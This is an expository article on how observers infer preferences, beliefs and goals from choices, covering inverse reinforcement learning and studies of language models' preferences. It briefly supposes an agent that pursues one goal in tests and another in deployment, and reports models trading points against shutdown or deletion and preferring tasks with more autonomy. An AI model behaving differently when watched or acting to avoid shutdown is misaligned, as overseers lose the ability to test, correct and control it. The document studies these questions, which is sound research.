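Suppose an agent picks writing over filing nine times in ten, and writing over translating just as often. An observer fits a logit model, in which the odds of picking *x* over *y* are *e* raised to the power *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*). In the fitted model, the utility of writing is ln 9 ≈ 2.2 higher than that of either other task. Filing and translating therefore have equal utilities, and the model predicts that an agent choosing between the two would pick each half the time.

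The observer has no direct evidence for this prediction, because the agent never had to choose between filing and translating. It might always choose filing, or it might have a preferential gap between the two. Anyone who reads the fitted utilities as the agent's preferences therefore assumes both completeness and attitude closure.

The observer can avoid these assumptions by offering the missing pair. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) has language models choose from every pair in its datasets. With 100 options, this takes 4,950 comparisons. Larger menus and lotteries remain untested, so predictions about them need further assumptions.

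### Ten choices out of ten

Suppose an AI system picks *a* over *b* ten times out of ten, and *a* is listed first every time. The chance of this result would be 1 in 1,024 if the system picked at random, so the observer can reasonably rule out random choice. But the system may prefer *a*, or it may treat both options as permissible and take whichever is listed first.

Swapping the order distinguishes these explanations:

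| The system | Picks *a* when *a* comes first | Picks *a* when *b* comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers *a* | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Permits both, takes the first | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Permits both, picks at random | About 5 of 10 | About 5 of 10 |

The observer should also vary the labels. If *a* keeps the label "A" when it moves to second place, a system that always answers "A" will still pick *a*.

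Swapping the order in which two options are presented does not show why the system permits both. It may be indifferent, have a settled gap in its preferences, or not have formed a preference yet. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that an indifferent model with no bias towards the first option should give each answer a probability of one half. But a model with a preferential gap might do the same.

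The small-improvement test can help separate indifference from a gap, but the order in which options are offered matters here too. The observer first checks that the system takes an improved *b* over the original even when the original comes first, and then offers the improved *b* after *a*. If the system's attitudes are closed and it is indifferent between *a* and the original *b*, it should take the improved *b*, while a system with a gap may still take *a*.

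A forced choice also prevents an undecided agent from putting off its decision. *Mind the Gap* (2026) therefore adds the answers "Equal" and "Depends" to a choice between two actions. "Equal" records neutrality separately, but "Depends", which also covers being unable to decide, still combines settled gaps in preference, unformed preferences and requests for more information.

### Separating beliefs from utilities

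An agent's choices also depend on its beliefs, and an observer who knows its utilities can sometimes infer those beliefs from its choices. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden variable determines which one works. As the odds change, an agent that maximises its expected score switches treatments at the point where their expected scores are equal.

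For example, suppose drug 1 cures only type 1 patients, drug 2 cures only type 2 patients, and the agent scores 1 for any cure. It believes with probability *q* that the patient is type 1. The observer announces that, with probability α, a type 2 patient will take this patient's place. Drug 1 now works with probability (1 − α)*q*, and drug 2 with probability (1 − α)(1 − *q*) + α. If the agent switches to drug 2 when α reaches ⅓, then

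⅔*q* = ⅔(1 − *q*) + ⅓,

so *q* = ¾. Richens and Everitt have proved a general theorem of this kind, which shows how to extract a causal model of the world from the choices of a sufficiently robust agent.

The calculation fails if the observer doesn't know the utilities. Suppose the agent values curing a type 1 patient twice as much as curing a type 2 patient. The left side of the equation doubles, and the same switching point now implies that *q* = ½. To tell this agent from one with *q* = ¾, the observer can offer a choice between one point if the patient is type 1 and one point with a known probability *r*. The agent with *q* = ¾ prefers the bet on the patient until *r* reaches ¾, while the other prefers it only until *r* reaches ½. Savage's closed domain of acts guarantees that such bets are available.

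Without them, the observer has to assume either the beliefs or the utilities. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe both approaches. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, and then estimate their utilities. In a study of professional tennis players, researchers instead assumed that servers want to win the game, and estimated their beliefs about where to serve. With an AI agent, the observer often wants to find out whether its utilities match the rewards its developers used in training, and so can't assume that they do.

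### One policy, many goals

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer an agent's goal from how it acts over time. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and a reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a policy alone does not rule out any reward function. They wanted to learn what people want, but the proof applies to any agent.

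They split the agent into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer who knows the policy π looks for a pair such that *p*(*R*) = π. For every policy and every reward function there is a planner that completes the pair, because one possible planner ignores the rewards and always produces π. For an agent that always picks *a* over *b*, all of these pairs fit:

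| Reward for *a* | Reward for *b* | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| 0 | 0 | Takes *a* whatever the rewards are |

Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, since the proof already assumes the observer knows the entire policy. Whatever someone then does on the agent's behalf, some reward function that fits the evidence makes their loss at least half the worst possible loss.

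Choosing the simplest pair does little to narrow the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few extra instructions turn the policy into any of the three kinds of pair in the table, so these pairs are about as simple as possible. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also adds very little to the program, so a reward function and its negative are about equally simple.

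Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than these. It has to include the exact size of each bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate or for wine. Favouring simplicity could therefore lead the observer away from the right answer. They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't supply.

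Even if an agent's choices satisfy the coherence axioms, an observer can describe the agent equally well as maximising some utility function *u* or as minimising −*u*. The observer can use a representation theorem to infer *u* only by assuming that the agent chooses what it prefers.

### How much later theorems recover

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes a particular planner and asks how far the policy then determines the reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for three standard assumptions:

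- An optimal agent takes only the best actions.
- A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses with probabilities that depend on the actions' values, as in the logit model.
- A maximum-causal-entropy agent maximises its rewards plus a bonus for randomness.

An observer learns the least from optimal behaviour. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for three actions lead to the same choice as rewards of 3, 1 and 2, so the observer learns which action is best but not how the others compare. Under the other two assumptions, the agent makes larger mistakes less often, so its mistakes carry information about how much better one action is than another. In the logit model, picking *a* over *b* nine times in ten implies a utility difference of 2.2, and picking it 99 times in 100 implies a difference of 4.6. This assumption about noise lets the observer measure utility differences, as lotteries do for von Neumann and Morgenstern.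 An agent that never varies its choice reveals at most a ranking, not how much better *a* is.

Even a noisy policy doesn't determine the rewards completely. Rawat and Rust explain that choices reveal only differences in value between actions available in the same state, where an action's value includes the later rewards it leads to. The observer can therefore add a bonus for entering a state and a matching charge for leaving it. In general, let *h* assign any number to each state, and let β be the discount factor, the weight the agent gives to rewards one step later. The rewards

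*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + β × (expected *h* of the next state) − *h*(*s*)

then produce the same behaviour as *r*. This change is called potential shaping.

Consider a delivery robot with a discount factor of 0.9. From the hall, it can turn right to the depot, where its run ends, or turn left into a charging room and continue to the depot from there. Setting *h* to 10 for the charging room and 0 elsewhere turns reward function A into B:

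| Action | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right in the hall | 4 | 4 |
| Turn left in the hall | 0 | 9 |
| Leave the charging room | 0 | −10 |

Under B, going left is worth 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, the same as under A, so the robot turns right in both cases. But suppose someone rebuilds the hall so that turning left also leads straight to the depot. A robot with reward function A still turns right, but one with B turns left because it now gets the 9 without losing the 10.

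Skalse and Abate prove that under the Boltzmann and causal-entropy assumptions, the only ambiguities that remain are potential shaping and changes that leave each action's expected reward the same. These ambiguities are harmless in the original environment, where all the remaining reward functions rank policies identically. But if the effects of actions change even slightly, an inferred reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly may be as wrong as possible about the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

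An observer can learn more about an agent's rewards by watching it in more than one environment. According to Rawat and Rust, a 2021 theorem shows that an agent's behavior in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines its rewards up to a constant. In the robot example, watching it after the rebuilding would distinguish A from B. Rawat and Rust add that some predictions about new environments hold even when the rewards remain ambiguous.

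But experiments of this kind assume that the agent has the same goal in every environment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists this among the strong assumptions under which behavioural experiments can in principle identify a goal. The observer must also have full information and be free to design environments, and the agent must maximise utility and generalise perfectly. An agent that pursues one goal in tests and another in use violates the assumption of a constant goal, and tests alone might not reveal the change.

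More recent results extend the theory without removing these limits. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the ambiguity from potential shaping comes from the model, so no statistical method can remove it using behaviour alone. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar limit for much more general sets of states and actions, under which the rewards for actions and situations that never occur can also vary arbitrarily. This matters for safety because the most worrying situations may be ones the agent has never been in.

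In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption of a specific planner. An observer watches several imperfect agents that share a goal, and sets in advance a limit on how far each may fall short of the best possible result. The observer can then rule out any reward function under which an agent would do worse than its limit allows. With enough varied agents, the remaining reward functions are close to those that fit optimal behaviour, even if no agent behaves optimally. The observer has to supply the limits because, as Armstrong and Mindermann found, if an agent could be arbitrarily bad at pursuing its goal, its behaviour would rule out nothing.

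Some wrong assumptions about the planner also do more harm than others. Skalse and Abate show that the optimality assumption is not robust to any error. The Boltzmann assumption still yields the right ranking of policies even if the observer misjudges how noisy the agent is. If the observer only wants to know which policies are best, it is enough that the agent tries every action sometimes and takes the best ones most often.

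### Options in the agent's own terms

So far we have assumed that the observer knows what the agent is choosing between, which is often doubtful. The system that takes whichever option comes first looks inconsistent if the observer takes its options to be *a* and *b*, but perfectly consistent if the observer takes them to be "the first answer" and "the second answer".

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a similar problem with a mouse that heads for a piece of cheese in a maze. The mouse may want that particular piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger. An observer can test some of these descriptions by swapping the cheese or adding other food, but a finer description is always possible. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too strong if the only argument is that descriptions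 can always be finer. If the mouse ignores a fresh piece of cheese, the observer learns that it doesn't want just any cheese, even though other questions remain open.

The observer may also be wrong about which options the agent had. Suppose an AI agent uses a slow tool because it has no access to the fast one. An observer who thinks both were available will infer a preference for the slow tool. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work showing that mistakes about the available options can have catastrophic effects on what an observer infers.

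In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) start from options as the agent describes them, in the form of short programs such as "if the market is strong, buy shares, else buy bonds". The tests, such as "the market is strong", are closed under "and" and "not". The choices are closed under "if … then … else", so any two choices and a test make a further choice. Blume and colleagues derive the agent's states and outcomes, as well as its probabilities and utilities, from preferences over these programs that satisfy a cancellation axiom. The preferences need not be complete, though the representation is less definite when they are incomplete.

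An agent may treat two descriptions of the same thing differently. For example, it may prefer "if the tests pass, release the program, else wait" to "if the tests do not pass, wait, else release the program". An observer who counts these as one option will call the agent irrational. Blume and colleagues can instead represent the agent as not recognising that the two are equivalent. The domain is still closed, but under operations in the agent's language, and the observer no longer assumes that the agent sees every logical equivalence.

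Blume and colleagues cite Grabiszewski's result that preferences over finitely many acts fit expected utility under some choice of states and outcomes if they are complete and transitive and satisfy a monotonicity condition. So an observer who can redescribe the options after seeing the choices is able to make almost any reasonably orderly agent look like an expected-utility maximiser. To test whether an agent maximises expected utility, the observer has to fix the descriptions beforehand, or find independent evidence of how the agent describes its options.

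### Patterns of choice or states of mind?

Some of these ambiguities matter only if a preference is more than a pattern of choice. On the behavioural reading, common in economics, preferences are choices or dispositions to choose. On the mental reading, they are the states of mind behind those choices. Daniel Hausman, for example, takes a preference to be an overall comparative evaluation of the options.

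The behavioural reading removes the puzzle about *u* and −*u*, because maximising *u* and minimising −*u* are the same pattern of choice. It also lets an observer attribute preferences to an AI system without settling whether the system has a mind. But this reading makes it hard to say that an agent wants one thing and regularly does another by mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann wanted to be able to say about people.

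In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) defends the behavioural reading even for those who want to explain choices by beliefs and desires. Everyday explanations cite broad desires, such as a desire for coffee, but decision theory needs preferences over much more specific outcomes, such as having coffee in the morning when one isn't late and there is enough left for a flatmate. Thoma doubts that people usually have separate attitudes to such specific outcomes. She also points out that economists have applied the theory to rats and pigeons, whose choices presumably have different causes from ours.

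The behavioural reading also avoids the doubt about whether a finite mind could hold every preference a closed domain requires. But Thoma concedes that the observer must describe the options in a way that fits what the agent believes about them. This reading therefore still requires some knowledge of how the agent represents its situation.

Theories of desire differ in how much they require beyond behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies these theories to language agents, which combine a language model with stored records of goals, plans and observations. In one simulated town, an agent whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party invited every resident and asked what activities they would like.

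- If a desire is a disposition to act and think in certain ways, or whatever best makes sense of an agent's behaviour, this agent wanted to hold the party.
- Representationalists also require suitable internal states. Here an observer can look for them directly, because the agent's goal is written in its memory.
- If desires require a disposition to feel pleasure, the agent's behaviour can't settle the question.

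Most AI systems do not store their goals as readable sentences, so an observer who adopts the mental reading has to study their internal workings. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look at both internal representations and dispositions to act. Rajcic and Søgaard warn that internal evidence raises some of the same problems as behavioural evidence. Researchers have trained classifiers to detect goal-directedness from a network's activations, but they first have to decide which training examples count as goal-directed and how finely to describe each goal.

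Developers who want an agent to have a preferential gap about being shut down can use the behavioural reading to claim only that the agent chooses as if it had a gap in the situations they tested. To claim that the gap is settled, they need to know why the agent chooses this way, because an agent that has never compared the two options may pass the same tests and then form a preference when it has more time to think.

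## What have tests of language models' preferences found?

When researchers force language models to choose between described outcomes, the more capable models show fewer preference cycles, and utility functions predict their choices better. But the results depend on the format of the question, and utilities fitted to a model's answers often predict its behavior in other settings poorly. Most of the tests also assume some form of closure. A prompt that allows only two answers imposes completeness, and a fitted utility scale supplies a comparison for every pair of outcomes, even if the researchers tested only a few.

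### Utilities from forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each prompt described two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked the model to reply with one letter. The researchers swapped the order of the outcomes and usually repeated each prompt ten times.

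They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly from one choice to the next. If outcome *x* has mean utility μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*), the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] ÷ √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the means differ by 1 and each variance is ½, the model chooses the better outcome 84 percent of the time. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues tested a sample, concentrating on outcomes that had similar estimated utilities or few comparisons so far, and the fitted utilities supplied the rest.

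They compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

- Completeness: more capable models chose more decisively, and more consistently when the wording changed.
- Transitivity: the probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1 percent in the largest models.
- Fit: the fitted utilities predicted choices outside the fitting data more accurately for larger models.
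- Expected utility: the utility of a lottery came closer to the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities.

The result for transitivity is impressive, because random choices between each pair of three outcomes form a cycle in two of eight cases, or 25 percent of the time. But a model that chooses at random because it is indifferent among the outcomes will produce cycles at the same rate, although its preferences are transitive. Some of the improvement may therefore come from larger models being more decisive.

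Decisiveness also differs from completeness. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has complete preferences but no decisive ones. An agent with incomplete preferences can't report the gaps when it may answer only "A" or "B", so this experiment assumes completeness and tests transitivity.

The lottery test examines preferences that the independence axiom entails, on a domain that includes some mixtures. A model can satisfy the expected utility axioms and still fail the test, because the utility scale comes from the randomness in the model's choices, not from lotteries. Suppose the fitted utilities of three outcomes are 0, 1 and 4, but the model ranks lotteries as if they were 0, 1 and 2. It will then be indifferent between the middle outcome and an even chance of the best or worst, although the fitted utilities imply that the lottery is better.

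### Order and neutral answers

Even the best models in the study sometimes gave the same letter whichever outcome was listed first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models expressing indifference when they have to choose. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Averaging over both orders counts "always A" as a 50–50 choice, which made the fitted utilities more accurate for many models.

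These results show that a model that always answers "A" to one question can still have preferences about others. They do not show that GPT-4o was indifferent between $3,000 and the car, because a preferential gap between them is also compatible with preferring $10,000 to the car and the car to $1,000. The small-improvement test would indicate a gap if GPT-4o preferred $3,100 to $3,000 but still answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,100 and the car. Recording "A" in both orders as a 50–50 choice treats gaps as indifference.

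Mazeika and colleagues also varied the language, punctuation, phrasing and labels of their prompts, and placed some prompts inside long programming logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, average utilities were highly correlated across these versions. This is good evidence that the overall ranking is stable, although choices between close options may still change.

Offering a neutral reply makes a larger difference. In *Mind the Gap*, 24 models compared 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and answered "Equal" or "Depends" in 48.2 to 100 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. Forcing a choice therefore makes many models look more decided than they are. But "Depends" is a sensible answer when a question doesn't say how much privacy or truthfulness is at stake, so the figures are not estimates of how often models have gaps in their preferences.

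Adding an option can also change a language model's choice between the existing ones. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, adding an investment that was worse than one already on the menu often changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. The logit model implies that these odds stay the same. Preferential gaps don't explain the change, because adding an inferior option doesn't change which options are acceptable. The way a language model picks among acceptable options may depend on the menu.

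*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that results of this kind vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices. It recommends using the results to diagnose how a trained system behaves, rather than as evidence that the system has a stable utility function.

### One ranking or several?

Thurstonian and similar models treat cycles as noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests this idea on seven open-weight language models, using four sets of 50 items. Two sets cover jokes and moral dilemmas, and the other two cover facts about city populations and isotope half-lives. Each model had to choose one item from each of the 1,225 possible pairs in a set, so the test imposes completeness but doesn't infer any missing comparisons.

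The test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If an agent chooses *a* over *b* at least half the time, and *b* over *c* at least half the time, the condition requires it to choose *a* over *c* at least as often as it makes either of those choices. For example, an agent that chooses *a* over *b* 70 percent of the time and *b* over *c* 80 percent of the time must choose *a* over *c* at least 80 percent of the time. In nearly all combinations of model and dataset, violations were more common than a single ranking with equally distributed noise could explain. They remained significant when the researchers held the wording and order of the prompts fixed.

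This counts against the simplest models of noise, but not necessarily against the Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering*, which gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose *a* has a mean utility of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while *b* and *c* always have utilities of 1 and 0. The agent chooses *a* over *b* 63 percent of the time, *b* over *c* every time, and *a* over *c* only 75 percent of the time. These choices violate the condition even though the average utilities form a single ranking.

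Different variances can't produce a cycle of majority choices, however, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. GPT-OSS 20B did produce such a cycle in the moral dilemmas. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

A mixture of rankings can explain this. Suppose a model picks one of three rankings at random with equal probability: *a*, *b*, *c*; *b*, *c*, *a*; or *c*, *a*, *b*. It will choose *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a* each two-thirds of the time, although every ranking is complete and transitive. In the experiment, mixtures of up to five rankings often predicted choices between untested pairs better than one ranking did. Gemma 4 31B's answers to the moral dilemmas required only one ranking, while human answers required between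 two and three.

Some of the variation is confusion rather than conflicting values. Cities have only one correct ranking by population, but DeepSeek-R1 14B's comparisons of their populations fitted a mixture in which two rankings placed Denver third and the most common one placed it 41st. The researchers also note that correlated noise could look like several rankings, and that they have no independent evidence for the rankings they infer.

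### Choosing a task and doing it

A choice between imaginary outcomes has no consequences for a model, so in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start work on the chosen one. The tasks included answering questions from the website Quora and doing professional work from GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations.

The models tended to choose shorter versions of tedious tasks, such as alphabetical sorting, more often than shorter versions of creative ones. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, and the correlation between capability and the probability of a cycle was −0.67. This result, from newer models and choices that had consequences, supports the finding in *Utility Engineering*.

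The evidence is weaker for professional tasks. When Wang and colleagues excluded models that strongly favoured one position on the menu, the correlation for GDPval weakened to −0.25 and was no longer statistically significant, while the correlation for Quora weakened only to −0.60. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all the models because they consider cycles incoherent whatever causes them. This is reasonable if the question is whether a model ranks tasks consistently. But cycles caused by a tendency to pick the first option are poor evidence of conflicting preferences about tasks.

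This method also combines observed and inferred comparisons. The 200 Quora questions form 19,900 pairs, of which each model was given 900. These were all the pairs within 20 groups of ten questions, so the transitivity test covers only cycles within a group. Any ranking of all 200 questions depends on the statistical model. As before, the forced choice imposes completeness.

AI companies have begun to run similar tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, covers its task preferences. According to *Task Preferences*, an unofficial summary of that part of the card, Anthropic compared 3,600 synthetic tasks in pairs. A task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted the model's preferences. Claude Mythos Preview was also the first of the Anthropic models tested to show a statistically significant preference for tasks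 that gave it more autonomy.

These results describe which features attract a model, but they don't establish that its preferences are closed or complete. A set of 3,600 tasks has almost 6.5 million pairs, so to rank the tasks in practice, researchers have to infer most of the comparisons. The analysis *do llms have stable preferences* builds on an earlier Anthropic test and, like that test, scores opting out as zero. The scores then indicate which tasks a model would rather do than opt out. But opting out is another option for the model to rank, and choosing it doesn't show whether the model has a preferential gap between two tasks.

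### From stated preferences to conduct

If preferences are dispositions that hold across situations, utilities fitted to a model's answers should predict its choices in other settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this with games. It fits utilities to each model's answers to direct questions, then uses them to predict the outcomes of each game's final round, where the model doesn't have to plan for later rounds. Predicted and actual outcomes differed most consistently in the model's own monetary payoff. So the models don't reliably make the choices that their fitted utilities imply.

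Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's preferences affect the quality of its work. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The prompt named either an outcome the model ranked high or one it ranked low.

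An agent that prefers one outcome to another, and believes better work makes funding more likely, has a reason to work harder for the outcome it prefers. The experiment therefore tests whether a model's preferences about ends carry over to the means. The preferences had no detectable effect on the quality of the work. Judges who didn't see the incentives preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is not significantly different from chance.

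| Contrast | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| Higher-ranked or lower-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Explicit request for effort or ordinary prompt | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" role | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no sponsor | 40.5% |

The other contrasts show that the models could have done better work and that the judges could tell. The result for harmful outcomes suggests that the models did not simply ignore what the sponsor would fund. But they may not have believed the sponsor was real, or they may try equally hard for any acceptable cause. The experiment shows that a model can rank outcomes consistently without treating them as incentives. Zhou and Ackerman also report that Slama and colleagues found that models' donation advice and refusals reflected their preferences, but that results for task performance were mixed or null.

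*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) had models decide whether a patient had an illness or defer the decision. The researchers separately asked each model for the probability of illness, then estimated the losses its decisions implied for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral. Suppose these losses are 1, 4 and 0.5, and the probability of illness is *p*. Diagnosing illness has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, and ruling it out has an expected loss of 4*p*. To minimize expected loss, the model should rule out illness when *p* is below 0.125, diagnose it when *p* is above 0.5, and otherwise defer.

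The fitted costs matched between 61 and 82 percent of decisions, depending on the model, while the costs that models reported when asked matched between 24 and 60 percent. This comparison favours the fitted costs, since the researchers chose them to explain those same decisions. Llama 4 Scout's best self-report did almost as well as its fitted costs, but the other models' self-reports were clearly inaccurate.

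This method treats deferral as a third option with a penalty, so it assumes completeness over three actions. It also assumes that beliefs and utilities are separate. But when Yamin and colleagues gave the models the correct probabilities, the fitted penalties changed too, and the models acted as if deferral had become worse relative to mistakes. Predictions that held the penalties fixed correlated weakly and negatively with the actual improvement (−0.26), while predictions that used the new penalties had a correlation of 0.75. Correcting a model's beliefs may therefore also change the preferences it acts on.

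The agreement between stated values and choices also depends on which answers the researcher allows. *Mind the Gap* compares models' rankings of the 16 values with their choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when both tests forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers about the values and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking. When models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, correlations for many of them fell to around zero or below, because few decisive choices remained. Forced comparisons may have hidden some agreement by recording preferences that the models did not have.

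*Alignment Revisited* (2025) similarly compares the principles that models state with their choices in detailed scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that both are hypothetical, since a model that says it would divert a trolley isn't actually diverting one. This is a fair objection to calling the choices revealed preferences, but a mismatch between a model's general and specific answers is still evidence of instability.

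*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) let eight models earn up to three points by choosing a number. In most scenarios, choosing 3 also brought the model a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or less computing power, whose intensity ranged from 0 to 10. The study tested each model with six types of consequence. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence met the study's standard for coherent preferences, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off.

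The second figure isn't evidence of incoherence. The prompt told the model to maximise its points, so a model that always chose 3 could have had a complete and transitive ranking that put points first, and a model that always avoided shutdown could have been equally consistent. Switching back and forth as the penalty increased is stronger evidence against a stable preference, and Mikaelson and colleagues found unstable transitions in 45.8 percent of combinations.

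### Lotteries and logical combinations

Lotteries are the only combined options that researchers test regularly. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests reasoning models against each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms separately, which can help identify where expected utility fails. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) maps the preferences of Gemma 2 9B over gambles with three possible outcomes. Each gamble corresponds to a point in a triangle, and expected utility requires the lines joining equally preferred gambles to be straight and parallel. Gemma's preferences fit neither this pattern nor a standard version of prospect theory, a model of how people choose under risk.

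Researchers have tested language models' beliefs about logically combined events. For any events *A* and *B*, the probabilities of *A* and of *B* should add up to the same total as those of "*A* or *B*" and "*A* and *B*". *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4's probability judgments systematically broke rules of this kind. Very few comparable tests cover preferences over negations, conjunctions and disjunctions, even though Jeffrey's theory assumes that an agent ranks them.

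*Utility Engineering* includes the nearest test, which uses uncertain events instead of stated probabilities. For example, "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" is in effect a disjunction of victories by individual candidates. The utility of such an event was roughly the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, and the match was closer in more capable models. But this comparison requires probabilities for the candidates and a reliable utility scale.

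### A test of the averaging condition

Jeffrey's averaging condition supplies a simpler test, because it requires only that a disjunction of two incompatible outcomes rank between them. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Choose two incompatible outcomes, such as a city spending the whole of a grant on a library or the whole of it on a swimming pool.
2. Add the disjunction: the city spends the whole grant on one of these, but the model doesn't know or choose which.
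3. Offer the model all three pairs, in both orders and with neutral answers available.

A model that prefers the library to the pool should rank the disjunction "library or pool" strictly between them. If it placed the disjunction at random, it would pass a third of the time, so the researcher needs many such examples. The wording matters because "library or pool" can also be read as an offer of a choice, which is the ambiguity behind Ross's paradox. A model that reads it this way may rank it as high as the library. A model that dislikes uncertainty for its own sake may rank the disjunction below both outcomes, which would violate the condition.

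A model could also pass by blending the two descriptions without considering how likely each outcome is. The researcher can check for this by varying the background information. If the city nearly always funds libraries, the model should value the disjunction almost as much as the library.

With a utility scale, the researcher can estimate the weights too. If the library has a value of 10, the pool 2 and the disjunction 8, the implied probability of the library, given that the city builds one of them, is (8 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2) = ¾. The researcher can compare this with the probability the model reports. But the ranking alone does not determine the weight. If the tautology has a value of 0 and all values are above −10, Bolker's transformation with *c* = 0.1 preserves the ranking but changes the weight to ⅚. A mismatch could therefore come from the utility scale instead of the model's preferences.

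The same condition applies to conjunctions. "You receive a kayak" is equivalent to "you receive a kayak and a paddle, or a kayak and no paddle", so a model should rank it between those two outcomes. For negation, the researcher can use a tautology such as "it will rain tomorrow or it won't" as a neutral point. If the model ranks an outcome above the tautology, it should rank the outcome's negation below it.

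Researchers can also use the test to examine gaps. Suppose a model's preferences fit two pairs of probability and value functions that rank the library and the pool in opposite orders. Both pairs place the disjunction between the two buildings, so they also disagree about how it compares with each building. A model with a gap between the library and the pool should therefore also have a gap between each of them and the disjunction.
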